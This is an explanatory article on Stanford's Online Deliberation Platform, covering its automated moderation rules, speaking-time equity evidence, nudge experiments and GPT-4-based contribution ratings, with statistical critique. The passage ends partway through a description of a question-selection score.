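# Ashish Goel's research on automated moderation and equal participation in online deliberation

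## How the platform replaces a human moderator, from 2018

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform is video-discussion software on which small groups, usually of 8 to 15 people, discuss a public question without a human moderator. Ashish Goel, a professor of management science and engineering at Stanford University, and his research group, the Crowdsourced Democracy Team, have developed it with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab since 2018. More than 30,000 people had used it by the end of 2025, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, October 2026), a chapter by three of the platform's designers that explains its rules in detail.

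The software does the procedural part of a moderator's work. It determines who speaks and for how long, prompts quiet participants, keeps time and moves the group through its agenda. The designers call this set of rules and prompts an automated moderator, and they claim that it does as well as a human moderator on measures such as participants' satisfaction or change of opinion.

### The job of a moderator in a Deliberative Poll

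The designers built the platform for one kind of event, the Deliberative Poll, which the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. According to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *What is Deliberative Polling?*, organisers first survey a random sample of the public on an issue. They send the sample balanced briefing materials and bring everyone together, traditionally for a weekend in one place. Participants discuss the issue in small groups, work out questions and put them to experts and politicians who disagree with one another. Then they answer the original survey again. Fishkin treats the change in their answers as an estimate of what the public would think if it had the time and the reason to inform itself. The center, since renamed the Deliberative Democracy Lab, counts more than 150 such events in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

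The small groups don't have to reach agreement, so the moderator's job is narrow. The *Online Deliberative Polling Facilitator's Guide*, written for a project of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lets moderators open the discussion with questions, invite silent members to speak, ask talkative ones to make room and bring a straying group back to its topic. If the group is discussing only one side of an issue, they may ask what people on the other side would say. They may not show an opinion, even by a facial expression, or add information from outside the briefing materials. They may not correct a false statement, though they can point to the relevant page or suggest the matter as a question for the experts. A show of hands is allowed only for choosing questions for the experts. Moderators should wait out silences, since somebody will eventually talk.

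Much of a human moderator's work is keeping time and managing turns, and much of the rest is restraint, which is easy for software. Noticing that a group has wandered off topic, or that one side of an argument is missing, is harder to automate because it requires following what people say.

Human moderators need training to hold back in this way, and every group needs one. Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*, put a typical online Deliberative Poll at 200 to 500 participants in rooms of 5 to 15, which requires between 14 and 100 moderators. They call hiring and training moderators to a consistent standard difficult and expensive. In *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Alice Siu, the center's associate director, spoke of hundreds of thousands of groups deliberating at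 once and said that training thousands of moderators for an online platform would be too hard.

In December 2022 the platform hosted a forum on bullying and harassment in the metaverse for 7,863 people from 32 countries, in 19 languages. Gelauff and colleagues list 1,736 hours of scheduled room time for it. To put a human moderator in every room, the organisers would have needed people trained to be neutral, in all 19 languages, to cover those hours.

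### The team and the growth of the platform

Fishkin and Siu were already looking for a way to move deliberation online when they began working with Goel's group, the Stanford Crowdsourced Democracy Team. Sukolsak Sakshuwong recalled this in an interview, the *2020-21 Magic Grant Profile*, published by the Brown Institute, a media-innovation institute that helped fund the project. The team lists among its earlier work a digital voting platform for participatory budgeting in Seattle, in which residents vote on how to spend public money.

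According to the chapter's statement of contributions, Goel provided senior oversight and secured funding for infrastructure and development. Lodewijk Gelauff managed the product and its strategic design. Sakshuwong designed the software architecture and did the core programming in the founding phase. Both were doctoral students in Goel's department at the time. The three thank Siu for turning deliberation organisers' needs into software requirements, Fishkin for the underlying work on deliberative polling, and the computer scientist Kamesh Munagala for early ideas and help with grants.

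The group presented the platform in a 2019 demonstration paper, *Deliberative Democracy with the Online Deliberation Platform*, at a conference on human computation and crowdsourcing. The designers started by trying to copy a human moderator's best practice as closely as software allowed. At that stage, only small pilots and classes had used the platform. The first event with more than 100 participants came in April 2020, when 157 people in Japan discussed solar power. The number of groups the software could host at a time grew from two or three at first to 50 by the spring of 2021.

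By December 2025, the list of events with at least 100 participants had 54 entries. It includes educational exercises and other formats besides Deliberative Polls. Its participant figures count everyone assigned to at least one room, generally more people than completed the surveys before and after the event.

### How a discussion runs

On the platform, a room is one small group discussing one agenda, typically for an hour. Organisers originally sent each participant a link to a particular room, but they could not keep the rooms to a similar size because they could not predict who would turn up. Since March 2021 the software has been able to wait for people to arrive, then draw at random from those present to fill the rooms one by one in alphabetical order. Latecomers go where there is space, so they can end up together in rooms late in the alphabet. Anyone comparing rooms has to take into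 account that assignment is therefore not fully random.

Members first go through the instructions and introduce themselves, which also lets them practise using the buttons. They then work through an agenda of usually three to six items. Each item is a proposal or question, with arguments for and against it that the organisers have vetted. A recorded voice introduces the item, sometimes after a short video, and the main arguments stay on the screen beside the speakers while the group talks.

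All microphones start muted. A participant who presses "Request to Speak" while nobody is talking gets the floor at once, with an enlarged video and a 45-second countdown. Otherwise, the participant joins a first-come, first-served queue that everyone can see. When the time is up, the software ends the turn and gives the floor to the next person in the queue. The previous speaker can rejoin at the back. If nobody is waiting, the same person can take another turn immediately, so the limit restrains long talkers only when others ask to speak.

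The only way to bypass the queue is "Interrupt Speaker", which opens a second microphone for 15 seconds while the current speaker's clock stops. The interrupter then has to wait 15 seconds before interrupting again. Participants mostly use it to report sound problems or ask for an urgent clarification.

A human moderator would turn to someone who had said nothing. The platform's substitute is the speaking nudge, an on-screen prompt that points to the request button. Three things trigger it:

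- Nobody in the room has spoken for 20 seconds, in which case everyone gets the prompt.
- One participant has not spoken for a set time, typically 180 seconds.
- A member of the organising staff sends it by hand.

The first trigger reacts to silence sooner than the guide for human moderators recommends, since the guide tells them to wait a silence out. The second applies to many people, and can include some who are neither shy nor left out. If twelve people spoke in strict rotation and used their full 45 seconds, each would wait over eight minutes between turns, so three minutes of silence need not mean that someone is struggling to take part. The nudge has an advantage over a moderator's question because only the recipient sees it, so nobody is put on the spot.

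The designers prepared up to 20 wordings in each language, and the software picks one at random. Since 2022, some wordings have referred to the argument that the room has discussed least. The software also randomly withholds some nudges that are due, which gives researchers a control group for testing whether the nudges work. From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault kept participants from seeing the nudges, although the logs recorded them as shown. It affected all events in those months, including a US discussion with 3,028 participants in October 2025.

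In early tests, the designers also tried a weighted queue, which took into account more than order of arrival. Gelauff and colleagues write that it was slightly more equitable but also more opaque, and that the tests showed a preference for the transparent version. They do not say how large the difference in equity was or how many people took part in the tests, so it is unknown how much equity the decision gave up. The choice is understandable, because people accept a queue they can see and might well suspect a hidden formula that let others go first. But a first-come queue favours whoever is quickest to ask, so the platform relies on nudges to bring in everyone else. Measurement of how evenly people then spoke began with the 2020 event in Japan.

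If the organisers want questions for an expert panel, participants spend the last 15 minutes writing them. Each participant may propose one. The group ranks the proposals, and the software combines the rankings by the Borda method, which gives a question more points the higher each person places it. Members then suggest improvements to each question, starting with the highest ranked, and its author edits the text. The group chooses two questions in two final rounds of ranking. The second round starts after the first result is known, so that the group can avoid choosing the same question in different words.

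### AI, fixed rules and human staff

Fixed rules with adjustable numbers control the queue, the countdown, the timing of the nudges, the division of the hour and the polls. A recorded voice introduces each item. Stanford HAI called the system a "moderator chatbot" in 2020, although it mostly doesn't listen to participants or reply to them.

AI works mainly in the background. Speech recognition produces a live transcript, and language software uses it to estimate how toxic and how relevant each contribution is and to track which arguments have come up. Some nudges mention an argument, which the software uses this tracking to select from text that humans have vetted. This is the only way AI ordinarily affects what participants see during a discussion. After the discussion, AI can also help condense the questions from all the rooms into a short list for the experts.

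The designers have been most careful to keep people in charge when handling abuse. A toxicity score above a threshold or a word on a list of banned terms triggers a report. Participants can also report abuse, off-topic talk, technical trouble or other problems. When a report concerns abuse or off-topic talk, the software privately polls everyone in the room except the person who complained and the person complained about, then flags the result for human supervisors. In the version that Stanford HAI described in 2020, a majority vote was enough to cut a speaker off for a few minutes, but in the 2026 account the supervisors decide whether and how to intervene.

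The platform is only partly "self-moderating", because it replaces the human moderator in each room with a few people who supervise many rooms at once. A monitor page shows them how long each room has been silent and what warnings it has produced, and they can enter any room unseen. Administrators can message a participant, stop them from speaking, block them altogether, force the result of a poll or move a whole room to another phase. A help desk deals with broken microphones and lost connections, and most of its requests arrive in the 15 minutes around the start of the first session.

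The platform lacks a human moderator's ability to read a discussion as it happens. Goel told Stanford HAI that a human can read body language and sense the undercurrents in a room. Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a person can tell from the conversation when to prompt someone or change the subject. They thought an automated moderator could not, so they relied instead on time limits found by trial and error.

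### How the software divides the hour

Early pilots showed that groups left to themselves would not reliably finish on time. Since April 2020 the software has forced the pace where necessary. Organisers give each agenda item a planned length. At the start of every item the software takes the discussion time that remains and divides it among the remaining items in proportion to those lengths:

time allotted to an item = time remaining × (planned length of the item ÷ total planned length of all remaining items)

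Any participant can press "Move On" to start a move-on poll, a private vote on whether to go to the next item. It passes if more than half of the responses are in favour and at least two people have voted yes. Because only responses count, two yes votes can pass the poll in a room of twelve if nobody else responds. At 90% and again at 100% of the allotted time, the software prompts the group to say whether it has covered all the arguments. At 120%, it moves the group to the next item regardless. The last item ends at 100%.

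Take a 60-minute room with three items of equal planned length. Instructions use about 5 minutes and writing questions takes 15, which leaves 40 for discussion. If the group never votes to move on, the time runs out as follows (in minutes and seconds):

| Agenda item | Time remaining at its start | Allotted time | Forced end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40:00 | 13:20 | 16:00 |
| Second | 24:00 | 12:00 | 14:24 |
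| Third | 9:36 | 9:36 | 9:36 |

The room finishes on schedule, but the third item gets only 60% as much time as the first. Adding items makes the split more uneven. With six equal items in the same 40 minutes, the first could run for 8:00 and the last would get about 4:05. In practice the times can be slightly more uneven, because the software lets everyone already in the queue speak before it changes the item, and three people waiting can add over two minutes. If a group votes to leave the first of three items after 8 minutes, the second is allotted twice as long, 16 minutes.

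Organisers normally set the order of the items, so if many rooms run over, the same proposal is cut short in all of them. If a survey then shows little change of opinion on that proposal, the reason may be its place on the agenda.

### Whether groups keep to the subject

The clock limits how long an agenda item stays open but does not control what people say during that time. There is no minimum time, so a group can vote to close an item after a minute. To keep the discussion relevant, the platform relies on encouragement, mainly through on-screen arguments, recorded introductions and nudges about neglected points. A participant who is tired of a digression can say so in the next turn or report the speaker as off-topic.

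In 2020 the team was trying out AI that would prompt a group whose conversation had gone off track, and Goel told Stanford HAI that the agenda tools "aren't perfect yet". Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues later explained that they had relied on participants to detect off-topic talk because existing machine-learning methods were not robust enough. They also mentioned language tools that help organisers see during an event whether a conversation is on topic, but warned that these work less well when agenda items are badly worded or lack detail.

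Gelauff and colleagues write that the displayed agenda was enough to keep the conversation on its topics "in the majority of cases". This is the designers' judgement from running the events, and they give no figure for it. Neither their chapter nor the 2023 one gives the share of speaking time spent on other subjects, the number of off-topic reports, or how often the rest of the room agreed with those reports. The platform records transcripts and estimates the relevance of contributions, so a count would be possible, at least for its own rooms.

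The 2023 chapter includes survey answers on a related question, whether the group discussion covered the important aspects of the issues. After the 2020 online event in Japan, 59.6% of participants agreed that it had and 16.6% disagreed. In two earlier Japanese polls, held in person with human moderators, 63.1% agreed and 10.2% disagreed in one, and 57.8% agreed and 11.3% disagreed in the other. The online event had the smallest gap between agreement and disagreement, but with about 150 respondents, the difference could easily be chance. Coverage also differs from relevance, since a group can discuss every argument on its list and still spend ten minutes off topic.

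## First evidence on parity and equal speaking time, 2020 and 2021

The designers first tested their claim of parity with data from the April 2020 event on solar power, in which 156 Tokyo residents took part in 15 groups of 8 to 12. Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues compared it with the two earlier in-person polls in Japan, which had human moderators. The 2012 poll, on energy and environmental policy, had 285 participants, and the 2014 poll, on snow removal in Sapporo, had 204. They concluded that the platform performed on par with the in-person events and that men and women shared speaking time more equally on the platform.

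### Satisfaction in three Japanese polls

After each event, participants rated statements about the discussion from 0 to 10. Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues counted 6 to 10 as agreement and 0 to 4 as disagreement. Subtracting the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed gives these net scores:

| Subject of the question | In person, 2012 | In person, 2014 | Platform, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
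| Small groups helped clarify my positions | 84.1 | 77.4 | 75.0 |
| Everyone had the opportunity to participate | 77.5 | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| Members participated relatively equally | 44.5 | 29.5 | 45.6 |
| Opposing arguments got consideration | −14.7 | 24.0 | 38.5 |
| The group covered the important aspects | 52.9 | 46.5 | 43.0 |
| I learned about people very different from me | 63.7 | 71.5 | 67.4 |
| Total | 308.0 | 311.5 | 336.8 |

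The paper reports slightly higher totals (310, 317 and 339) for seven questions, although it lists only six. The platform has the highest total on either count, but its lead over the 2012 poll comes entirely from the question about opposing arguments. Without that question, the totals are 322.7 for 2012, 287.5 for 2014 and 298.3 for the platform, which puts it between the two human-moderated events.

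That question is also the hardest to compare. As printed, it asks whether "the discussion platform" tried to make sure that opposing arguments were considered. People in a meeting room in 2012 can't have answered it in that form and were probably rating their moderator. The platform shows arguments on screen, which makes it easy for online participants to agree.

The Japanese events of 2012 and 2020 differed more than the paper suggests in calling them "an apples-to-apples comparison", with a similar topic and a similar pool of participants. The 2020 participants all lived in Tokyo. *エネルギー・環境の選択肢に関する討論型世論調査 調査報告書* (2012), the survey report by the 2012 poll's executive committee, describes a random telephone survey of 6,849 people across the whole country, from whom the 285 participants came. The stakes also differed. *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (Sone, 2014)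 recounts that the government commissioned the 2012 poll before deciding on national energy policy, including nuclear power. The 2020 event was a university research project about solar energy.

Participants weren't randomly assigned to the two kinds of event, which took place eight years apart, and the medium changed along with the moderator. If people like discussing politics from home, that could hide a drop in ratings from removing the human moderator, while awkward video calls could hide a rise. The scores make it unlikely that participants found automated moderation much worse, but they don't show how the same people would have rated the same online discussion with a human moderator.

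Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues also compared three online polls, in Japan, Hong Kong and Canada, with seven in-person polls from several countries. Most of the online scores fell within the in-person range. They present the comparison only as a check that Japan was not an outlier, because the topics and populations differed and they had to convert some published scores to a common scale.

### Speaking time in Tokyo

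The platform logs the length of every turn, so the researchers could measure speaking time in Tokyo directly, but for 2012 they had only the published average word counts.

| Event | Men | Women | Ratio of men to women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan 2012, in person | 996 words | 689 words | 1.45 |
| Japan 2020, platform | 293 seconds | 302 seconds | 0.97 |
| Hong Kong 2020, platform | 487 seconds | 426 seconds | 1.14 |

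Words and seconds are different units, but men would have to talk far faster than women for that to explain a 45% gap. Neither online difference was statistically significant, but a moderate gap is still possible. Calculations from the published significance test show that the Tokyo figures are consistent with men speaking anywhere from about a quarter less than women to about a fifth more, so a gap as large as the one in 2012 is very unlikely. In Hong Kong, men could have spoken up to about a third more than women.

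Women were also underrepresented in the 2012 poll, while the Tokyo organisers matched the city's gender ratio. The number of women in a group can affect how much each of them speaks. *Demographics and (Equal?) Voice* (Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which women's participation depended on the group's gender balance and its rule for reaching decisions. Some of the improvement between 2012 and 2020 may therefore come from recruitment.

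The analysis covers 27 of the 45 room sessions. It excludes the final round, which was a shorter debriefing, and three rooms with serious technical trouble. Excluding those three rooms may make the platform look better than it was, because a broken microphone reduces someone's speaking time, and this rarely happens in face-to-face discussions.

For age, income and education, they report rank correlations with speaking time, which run from −1 to 1 and measure whether people higher on one scale also tend to be higher on the other. Older participants tended to speak longer (0.28), as in 2012. The correlations with income (0.04) and education (0.03) were close to zero. With about 150 people, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.16 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a weak advantage for richer or better-educated participants.

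Speaking time was nearly equal between men and women but varied widely between individuals. The average participant spoke for 165 seconds per session, with a standard deviation of 123 seconds. Someone one standard deviation above the average spoke for nearly five minutes, and someone one standard deviation below it spoke for about 40 seconds. In their abstract, Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues reasonably describe the evidence on gender as "preliminary".

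### Gender gaps under human moderators

The 2012 poll is only one possible baseline, and participation in it may have been unusually unequal. Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues cite conflicting results from other polls. Marlène Gerber found that women and working-class participants spoke substantially less than others in a face-to-face Deliberative Poll across the European Union. Siu found no significant difference in how much more and less privileged participants spoke in one face-to-face and four remote polls. All of these polls had human moderators.

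A 2012 trial for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the agency behind the moderators' guide described earlier, provides a better baseline. The organisers randomly assigned people to four forms of discussion, and 961 took part. One was an online Deliberative Poll by voice, in which student facilitators intervened little. The other three met face to face, though one added an online text forum. Showers, Tindall and Davies (2015), in *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face*, calculated each person's share of the words spoken. Gender made no significant difference in the online poll or in two of the face-to-face forms. In the third, a single two-hour session, women spoke less, but the correlation was weak (−0.15).

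The Tokyo result is good, but achieving it doesn't require an automated moderator. An online Deliberative Poll with human facilitators had already shown no clear gender gap years before the platform existed.

In the same online groups, white participants contributed a larger share of the words and Black participants a smaller share, and better-educated people also contributed more. Showers and colleagues also measured inequality between individuals using the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone contributes equally and 1 if one person does all the talking. The index was 0.44 for the online poll and ranged from 0.35 to 0.45 for the face-to-face forms. A single ratio is a poor summary because a discussion can look equal by gender but unequal by race, education or individual share.

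Kennedy and colleagues found similarly mixed results in 275 human-moderated online text discussions with more than 1,600 participants. Men and women contributed about equally, but non-white participants and the oldest participants contributed less.

How a discussion starts may matter as much as who moderates it. Levy and Sakaiya (2020), in *Effect of deliberation style on the gender gap in deliberative participation*, had Japanese university students discuss divisive policies in two styles. A gender gap appeared when students began by stating their opinions, but not when they began by examining factual information. The platform opens each agenda item with prepared arguments, which is closer to the second style. This format could have helped in Tokyo, separately from any effect of the queue and the prompts, but nobody has tested it there.

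### Young Americans in 2021

The Tokyo result did not carry over to a larger event a year later. On 1 and 2 May 2021, 664 young Americans took part in "Shaping Our Future", a Deliberative Poll on the platform. They discussed electoral reform on the first day, and a proposed Civilian Climate Corps and economic inequality on the second. Young Jee Kim, a communication researcher at Stanford, used data from the Deliberative Democracy Lab to analyse 9,810 speeches in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?* (2025). The speeches came from 116 groups, 60 on the first day and 56 on the second.

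Her statistical model has two parts. One estimates who stays silent, and the other estimates how long the rest speak. It considers gender, race and education together and allows for differences between groups. The education baseline is students working towards a bachelor's degree, who made up nearly half the participants. Among people who spoke, Kim found these differences in speaking time:

| Comparison | Day one | Day two |
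|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women | 34% longer | 54% longer |
| White participants compared with others | 22% longer | 27% longer |
| Bachelor's degree or further study, compared with bachelor's students | 30% longer | 54% longer |
| Less education, compared with bachelor's students | 5% longer | 26% longer |

The model multiplies these effects. A woman of colour studying for a bachelor's degree would speak for about 150 seconds on the first day, and a white man with a degree for about 320. On the second day the estimates are 145 and 436 seconds, a threefold difference.

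Bachelor's students spoke less than people with either more or less education. But on the first day, when 61 of 589 participants never spoke, the odds of silence were 3.8 times as high for people with less education as for bachelor's students. On the second day, 39 of 544 never spoke, and the difference by education was no longer statistically significant. Men and women did not differ significantly in their odds of silence on either day, so the gender gap came from how much they spoke once they had started.

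Kim's intervals around these estimates are very narrow. For men on the first day, the 95% interval runs from 33% to 36% longer. This is probably much too narrow, although Kim does not say this herself and it is an inference from her published averages. She models seconds of speech as a Poisson count, which suits independent events such as calls arriving at a switchboard. Seconds of speech are not independent, because someone who is talking now will probably still be talking a second later. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so an average of 208 seconds implies a standard deviation of about 14, but the actual standard deviation was 203.

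Allowing for the real spread puts the gap for men at roughly 15% to 55% on the first day and 30% to 80% on the second. The gaps for men, White participants and highly educated participants are all still clearly above zero after this correction, though the last two could be as small as 5% on the first day. The extra 5% for less-educated speakers is no longer clearly above zero.

Gender, race and education together explain only 2% to 3% of the variation in speaking time in Kim's model. The rest comes from other factors, perhaps confidence or interest in the topic. An average gap of a third can still matter in a process meant to give everyone an equal hearing.

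Kim's study has no human-moderated group for comparison, so it can't show whether human moderators would have narrowed or widened these gaps. Most participants were a convenience sample from 35 colleges and universities and don't represent young Americans in general. Participants chose whether to return for the second day, and the topics changed, so the wider gap that day has several possible causes.

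### Whether the longer speakers swayed the others

Speaking longer is a more serious problem if it brings more influence over others' opinions. Kim tested this in two ways. First, for each combination of a group and an issue, up to 460, she checked whether the group's average opinion had moved towards the view its advantaged members held beforehand. If it had, she counted the combination as "dominated". She repeated the count for eleven definitions of advantage, based on being male, White or more educated, alone or together.

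The share of dominated combinations ranged from 48% to 58%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The figure for men was 55%, or 248 of 448. That is slightly more than chance would usually produce, but the same groups appear under several issues, so the combinations aren't independent and the excess may mean little. The measure records only the direction of a change, so a group that moved a tenth of a point towards its advantaged members counts the same as one that moved three points.

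In her second test, Kim identified the most expressive quarter of each group, ranked by speaking time, number of turns, number of reasoned arguments and formality of language. She tested whether the gap between their initial opinion and another participant's predicted that participant's final opinion. The gap had a significant overall effect on two of eight agenda items. On ranked-choice voting, participants moved towards the expressive members' opinion. On giving vulnerable communities priority in the Climate Corps, a larger gap was associated with lower support for the proposal.

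Less-educated participants seemed more inclined to conform on a regional minimum income and a wealth tax, but the pattern reversed on funding for the Climate Corps. Kim concludes that advantaged participants' opinions "did not necessarily influence" those of less advantaged ones. Her results support this cautious wording, since they make consistent domination unlikely but don't rule out influence on particular issues. Participants also read briefing materials and heard experts, which may have weakened the effect of unequal talk in the rooms.

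### Equal access and equal use

The speaking queue gives everyone in a room the same access, but people who ask to speak more often can still get more speaking time, because the software limits only the length of turns, not their number.

In a room of ten people with 40 minutes for discussion, each person gets four minutes if all ten constantly rejoin the queue and use their full turns. If only three do so and the others never ask to speak, those three get more than 13 minutes each and the others get none, under the same queue rules.

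Kim's figures fit this explanation. On the first day, men spoke for 34% more time than women, mostly because they took 27% more turns. Their turns were only about 6% longer. The average turn lasted 26 seconds, well under the platform's usual 45-second limit, so a stricter limit would have done little to close the gap. On the second day, men's turns were about 16% longer, but most of the difference still came from men taking more turns.

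Participants in Japan also distinguished between the opportunity to participate and equal participation. After the 2020 event, 79% agreed that everyone had the opportunity to participate, but only 64% agreed that members had participated relatively equally. The gap also existed in 2012 with human moderators, when the figures were 82% and 61%.

Unequal use is not always unfair, because a participant may have nothing to add or may have heard someone else make the point already. In the logs, that person looks the same as one who wanted to speak but hesitated, or who needed longer to find the words and saw the group move on. But on the first day in 2021, silence was much more common among people with less education, and personal preference is unlikely to fully explain that. The platform relies on its speaking nudges to draw in people who never join the queue.

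## Testing prompts to quiet participants and other AI tools, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, the software has randomly withheld about 15% of the prompts to speak that are due after three minutes of silence. This makes it possible to measure whether the prompts work.

*Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 1,368 English-language rooms with 4,654 participants, collected between July 2022 and March 2024. Participants made a request to speak within 30 seconds of 2,929 of the 27,899 nudges sent (10.5%) and 332 of the 5,222 nudges skipped (6.4%).

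A nudge therefore made a request 65% more likely. The rise was 4.1 percentage points, or about one extra request for every 24 nudges. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since the published counts give a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 4.9 points, or somewhat wider after allowing for people who received several nudges.

Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues call the nudges "highly effective", which describes the relative increase in requests better than the absolute increase. About 1,770 of the 2,929 requests would have come without a nudge. The other 1,155 or so are less than one extra request per room, although the software sent each room an average of 20 nudges.

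The first nudge a participant receives works best, with a response rate of around 15%. The rate then falls quickly, and participants speak about as often after a fourth nudge as when a nudge is skipped. The researchers sensibly conclude that a few well-timed nudges are better than many. The rate may fall because people tire of the prompts, or because those who reach a fourth nudge are the least willing to talk. If those people would hardly ever speak unprompted, a fourth nudge could still have some effect on them, even if their response rate only matches the average for skipped nudges.

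### Extra speech or earlier speech

Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues report results only for the 30 seconds after a prompt, which is too short to tell whether the prompt made people speak more or just sooner. Someone who would have asked for the floor a minute later may ask now because of the prompt, and still say no more overall. A better test would compare participants whose first prompt appeared with those whose first prompt the software skipped, measuring how much they spoke during the rest of the discussion.

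They also did not test whether total speaking time became more equal, but their counts suggest that any direct effect was small. The nudges produced roughly 1,020 extra contributions, or about three for every four rooms. At the average turn of 26 seconds that Kim found in the 2021 event, this adds about 20 seconds of speech to an hour-long room. The true effect could be larger if a first turn gives hesitant participants the confidence to speak again, or smaller if the nudges mostly led people to say sooner what they would have said anyway.

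Because the three-minute trigger also applies to people who speak regularly, some of the extra turns may have gone to them rather than to quiet participants. The gaps by gender, race and education in 2021 arose on a platform that already had nudges, so nudges alone do not guarantee equal participation.

### Rating contributions with GPT-4

More speech is only useful if it adds something to the discussion. Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to judge whether thousands of contributions did. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the results show what was possible in 2024 but are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

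For each contribution, GPT-4 received the topic, a transcript of everything said earlier on the same agenda item and the contribution itself. It rated from 1 to 5 how far the contribution:

- gave examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point
- introduced new ideas, perspectives or solutions
- built on earlier statements and the proposal
- raised points likely to improve the discussion that followed.

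The researchers call the first criterion "justification", but it covers only justification by example, so a speaker who gives a sound reason without an example could get a low score.

To check the ratings, eight research assistants from the lab rated 30 statements from the 2021 event, half of them made by men and half by women. The agreement index in the table below is 1 if all annotators give the same rating and 0 if their ratings vary as much as random picks from the five options. By the convention the researchers follow, values up to 0.50 indicate weak agreement and values from 0.51 to 0.70 indicate moderate agreement.

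| Criterion | Agreement between annotators | GPT-4's average minus annotators' average | Annotators needed to beat GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples or anecdotes | 0.52 | −0.64 | Two |
| New ideas | 0.45 | −0.42 | Three |
| Builds on earlier points | 0.61 | +0.24 | Three |
| Likely to improve discussion | 0.50 | +0.31 | Three |

For the last column, the researchers compared GPT-4 with each individual annotator, pair and trio. They treated the average rating of the remaining annotators as the correct answer and checked which came closer. GPT-4 beat individual annotators on all four criteria and pairs on all but the first, but trios beat GPT-4 on all four.

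This makes GPT-4 a reasonable substitute for one research assistant, but that is an easy standard to meet because the assistants' own ratings typically differ by about a point. A newer model might come closer to their average, but with only 30 statements and weak agreement among the assistants, it would still be hard to tell how good its ratings were.

GPT-4 gave lower scores than the annotators on the first two criteria and higher scores on the other two. A constant bias matters little when comparing nudged contributions with others, because it shifts both averages equally, but a bias that depends on the speaker would matter more. On new ideas, GPT-4 scored men's statements 0.62 lower than the annotators did and women's 0.21 lower. With 15 statements from each group, the difference may be due to chance, but researchers would need to check it before using such ratings to study equality between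 men and women.

### The quality of prompted contributions

Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues then compared the ratings of nudged contributions (those requested within 30 seconds of a nudge) with the ratings of three other groups: contributions after skipped nudges, all other contributions, and other contributions by the same participant. The last two comparisons used the 2021 event and the North American and British rooms of the 2022 metaverse forum. The table shows how much higher or lower the nudged contributions scored.

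| Criterion | Compared with contributions after skipped nudges | Compared with all other contributions | Compared with the same participant's other contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples or anecdotes | +0.05 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| New ideas | +0.07 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| Builds on earlier points | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Likely to improve discussion | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

All the differences are tiny on a five-point scale. The small deficits in the middle column probably reflect who receives nudges, since less frequent speakers also tended to score slightly lower. The deficits almost vanish when people are compared with themselves. The researchers conclude that nudges produce more ideas without lowering quality.

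Skipping nudges at random makes the participants who received one comparable with those who did not. But the nudge changes who speaks, so those who went on to speak in each group aren't necessarily comparable, and comparing the quality of what they said is not a randomised experiment.

About 39% of the contributions after a nudge were extra, and the rest would have come anyway. If the nudge did not change the rest, they dilute any difference in the average, so a gain of 0.05 overall would mean a gain of 0.13 among the extra contributions. The uncertainty grows in the same way. With only about 300 contributions after skipped nudges, the published spread of scores suggests that the extra ones could be anywhere from 0.3 points worse to 0.5 points better on examples and anecdotes.

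Comparing each participant's contributions after a nudge with their own contributions at other times avoids some of these problems. The 95% intervals for this comparison rule out an average drop of more than about 0.11 points on any criterion. But it covers only the 607 participants who contributed at least once after a nudge and at least once at another time. It leaves out anyone who spoke only when prompted, and the nudges are most meant to help those people.

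The researchers also removed contributions of fewer than 100 characters, or about 20 words, because short transcripts are less reliable. If some nudges drew only a brief "I agree", the quality scores would not reflect those replies. The evidence makes a large fall in quality unlikely, but it can't show that the extra contributions were as good as the rest.

### A year of missing nudges

Data from February 2025 to February 2026 need more care because a fault in that period caused the logs to record nudges that nobody saw. Gelauff and colleagues disclosed the fault in October 2026. It does not affect the 2024 findings, whose data end in March 2024. Of the 54 large events on the platform's list, 13 fall in the affected months. These 13 had about 6,400 participants and include a randomised trial in Nepal.

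Anyone who treats that year's logs as accurate will compare two groups that saw no nudge, and may conclude that nudges don't work. Combining the data with earlier years makes the error harder to notice. If half the combined nudges came from the faulty period, an effect of 4 percentage points would appear to be about 2.

Speaking times from these events can still be accurate, but the platform was running without nudges, its main way of inviting quiet people to talk. Neither good results nor unequal participation at these events can therefore show whether the nudges work. Comparing whole events with and without nudges would not isolate their effect either, because topics and participants differed and the team also changed its video system and speech recognition in the spring of 2025.

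The experiment with skipped nudges could have exposed the fault much sooner, because sent nudges should have produced more requests than skipped ones. The October 2025 event alone had 682 rooms, which should have been enough to show that the usual gap had disappeared.

### Choosing questions for the experts

The group has used AI more freely after discussions end, when the rooms' questions have to be cut to the few that the experts have time for. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025; published in conference proceedings in 2026) presents a measure of how well the chosen questions represent all those submitted.

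Software converts each submitted question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses the similarity between two lists to estimate how much the author of one question would value the other. An author's satisfaction with a selection is the similarity between their own question and the closest one selected.

The test comes from a principle in voting theory called justified representation. If the experts answer *k* of *n* questions, any group of at least *n ÷ k* authors with similar interests deserves one of the places. The software looks for groups that the selection has let down. It takes each submitted question in turn and finds the largest group whose members all match that question better than any of them matches anything in the selection. The score is then:

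score = size of the largest dissatisfied group ÷ (*n* ÷ *k*)

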